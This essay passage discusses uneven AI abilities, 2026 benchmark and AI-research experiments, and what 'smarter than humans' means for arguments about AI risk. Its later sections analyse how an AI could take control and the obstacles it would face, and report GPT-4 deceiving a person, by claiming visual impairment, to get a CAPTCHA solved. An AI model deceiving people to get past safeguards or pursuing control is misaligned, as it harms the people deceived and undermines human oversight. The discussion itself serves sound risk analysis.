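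Language models' abilities are also correlated, so a high score in mathematics is a good sign that a model will beat other models at coding, but not that it will beat people. A single result is therefore evidence of a mind's wider abilities only relative to others of its kind.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that errors prove little "on their own". A recurring foolish error can matter a great deal if other work depends on the same skill. A system that gets a simple step wrong once in a hundred times has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred such steps without a mistake. A system that can't notice and fix these errors has a serious weakness, however brilliant it is at each step.

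### Mathematics solved, research rejected

The results of 2026 fit the idea of strange intelligence well. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems that almost nobody could solve. R&D World reported that Astra, using the harness that preserved its reasoning, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. But the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize warned that mastering them doesn't prove general intelligence.

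In research, nobody supplies the rules or says when the problem is solved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models with tools that let them carry out long tasks by themselves. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computers for running experiments. The human teams then graded the results.

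They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had found a few minor results that interested the authors. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them too soon and settled for weak negative findings. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but chose its method after five hours. Both agents spent less than half of their credit. When reviews from other AI systems pointed out serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats and continued.

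The experiment also suggests that an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses is hard to predict. Before they saw any results, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents overcame all but one of the technical obstacles. Most of the collaborators did correctly predict that the agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't.

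Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. In a second test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways with different software. Neither test used Astra, so Astra's mathematical results and the failed papers don't show the uneven abilities of a single model. Most people couldn't write a paper that NeurIPS would accept, so the agents' failure shows that they were worse at research than these specialists, but is little evidence of how they compare with a typical adult.

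### Later tests

AI agents show the same unevenness in OpenAI's own work. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents could complete 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana*, 2026).

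People still came up with most of the ideas. The researchers who handled GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every central idea. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One researcher told the company that they had no confidence people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

A much larger experiment let 936 agents from 35 laboratories do research for 12 weeks, with people choosing the broad topics. As Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes it, the agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average marks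 out of ten:

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims that match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

If we count only rigour and novelty, the agents come out ahead unless novelty gets more than about 83 per cent of the weight. But the study also measured novelty in another way. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 89 per cent of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or kind of problem, compared with 20 per cent of the agents'. If we turn those figures into marks of 8.9 and 2, humans come out ahead once novelty gets more than about 23 per cent of the weight. The comparison is unsettled because the order depends on how we mark novelty as well as on how much we value it. Both sets of marks for the agents also come with the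 warning that AI systems may favour the kind of writing they produce.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a smaller test in political science. Nineteen models proposed studies of American politics, and human graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading expert. The graders judged GPT-4's research designs better than Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the leading models released from January 2026 onwards beat him on design, but most still lost on whether the question was worth asking.

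However, the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is even well defined. If it isn't, the models' apparent weakness partly reflects the graders' taste. This complicates the conclusion that machines can carry out research but can't choose what to study. Researchers can check rigour by rerunning the code, but they have no similar way to check importance, so the ability in which people seem to lead is also the hardest to measure.

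These tests don't settle whether the machine is smarter overall. A system like Astra is far ahead of a typical adult in mathematics and many other subjects that can be tested in writing, but experts still seem to have better judgement about research. It is reasonable to call the machine smarter if you count mainly academic problem-solving, and to disagree if you give more weight to original ideas or to getting around in the physical world.

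### Smarter overall, or able to win?

A machine can win a particular contest against a human without being smarter overall, as Deep Blue did when it beat the world chess champion in 1997. A clever general can also lose to a dull one who has ten times as many soldiers. To predict the winner, we need to know which abilities the contest requires, how much each matters, and what resources each side has.

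A contest also solves much of the problem of how to weight different abilities, because the task determines which ones matter. Skill at poetry, for example, doesn't help a machine break into a computer network. People who disagree about whether a machine is smarter than its makers can still test whether it can get past a network's defences.

Arguments about the risks of AI depend on the claim that a machine could beat humans at certain tasks. Bensinger says that Bostrom cares about intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future. Bostrom singles out strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. A machine that beat us at these could be dangerous even if it wrote bad novels and misread simple pictures. So even if Kelly is right that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, that doesn't refute the argument about risk.

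Being smarter wouldn't guarantee victory either, and Davis's elephant and Kelly's missing collider support this point more effectively. A machine might need factories, money or years of experiments, and billions of people might not want it to succeed. Anyone who argues that AI could take control has to explain how it would get past these obstacles, and placing it higher on a scale of intelligence doesn't explain that.

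Unevenness matters most in large contests, because they draw on many abilities. Suppose a plan has five stages, and a system has a 95 per cent chance of success at four of them and a 10 per cent chance at the fifth. The whole plan has about an 8 per cent chance of success, and making the first four stages certain would raise that only to 10 per cent. One bad weakness can ruin an ambitious plan, as Easwaran expects, and opponents who knew about the weakness could make sure the plan depended on the weak ability.

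But a system may be able to get help with what it does badly. Schneider mentions that GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs, by claiming to be visually impaired. GPT-4 couldn't solve it alone. A weakness protects people only if the system can't avoid it, fix it or get someone else to do the task, and Kirgis's collaborators found it hard to predict where the weaknesses would be.

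The argument for an intelligence explosion depends more narrowly on how good machines become at designing better AI. Its supporters need to claim only that machines will become good enough at every part of AI research that now needs a person, not that they will be better than people at everything. If choosing what to investigate is one of those parts, the agents' poor judgement in 2026 was a real obstacle to an explosion, and their mistakes with everyday pictures mattered much less. Reeves credits Easwaran with noticing that Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, two prominent writers on AI risk, prefer to avoid the term AGI and talk about the particular capabilities that worry them.
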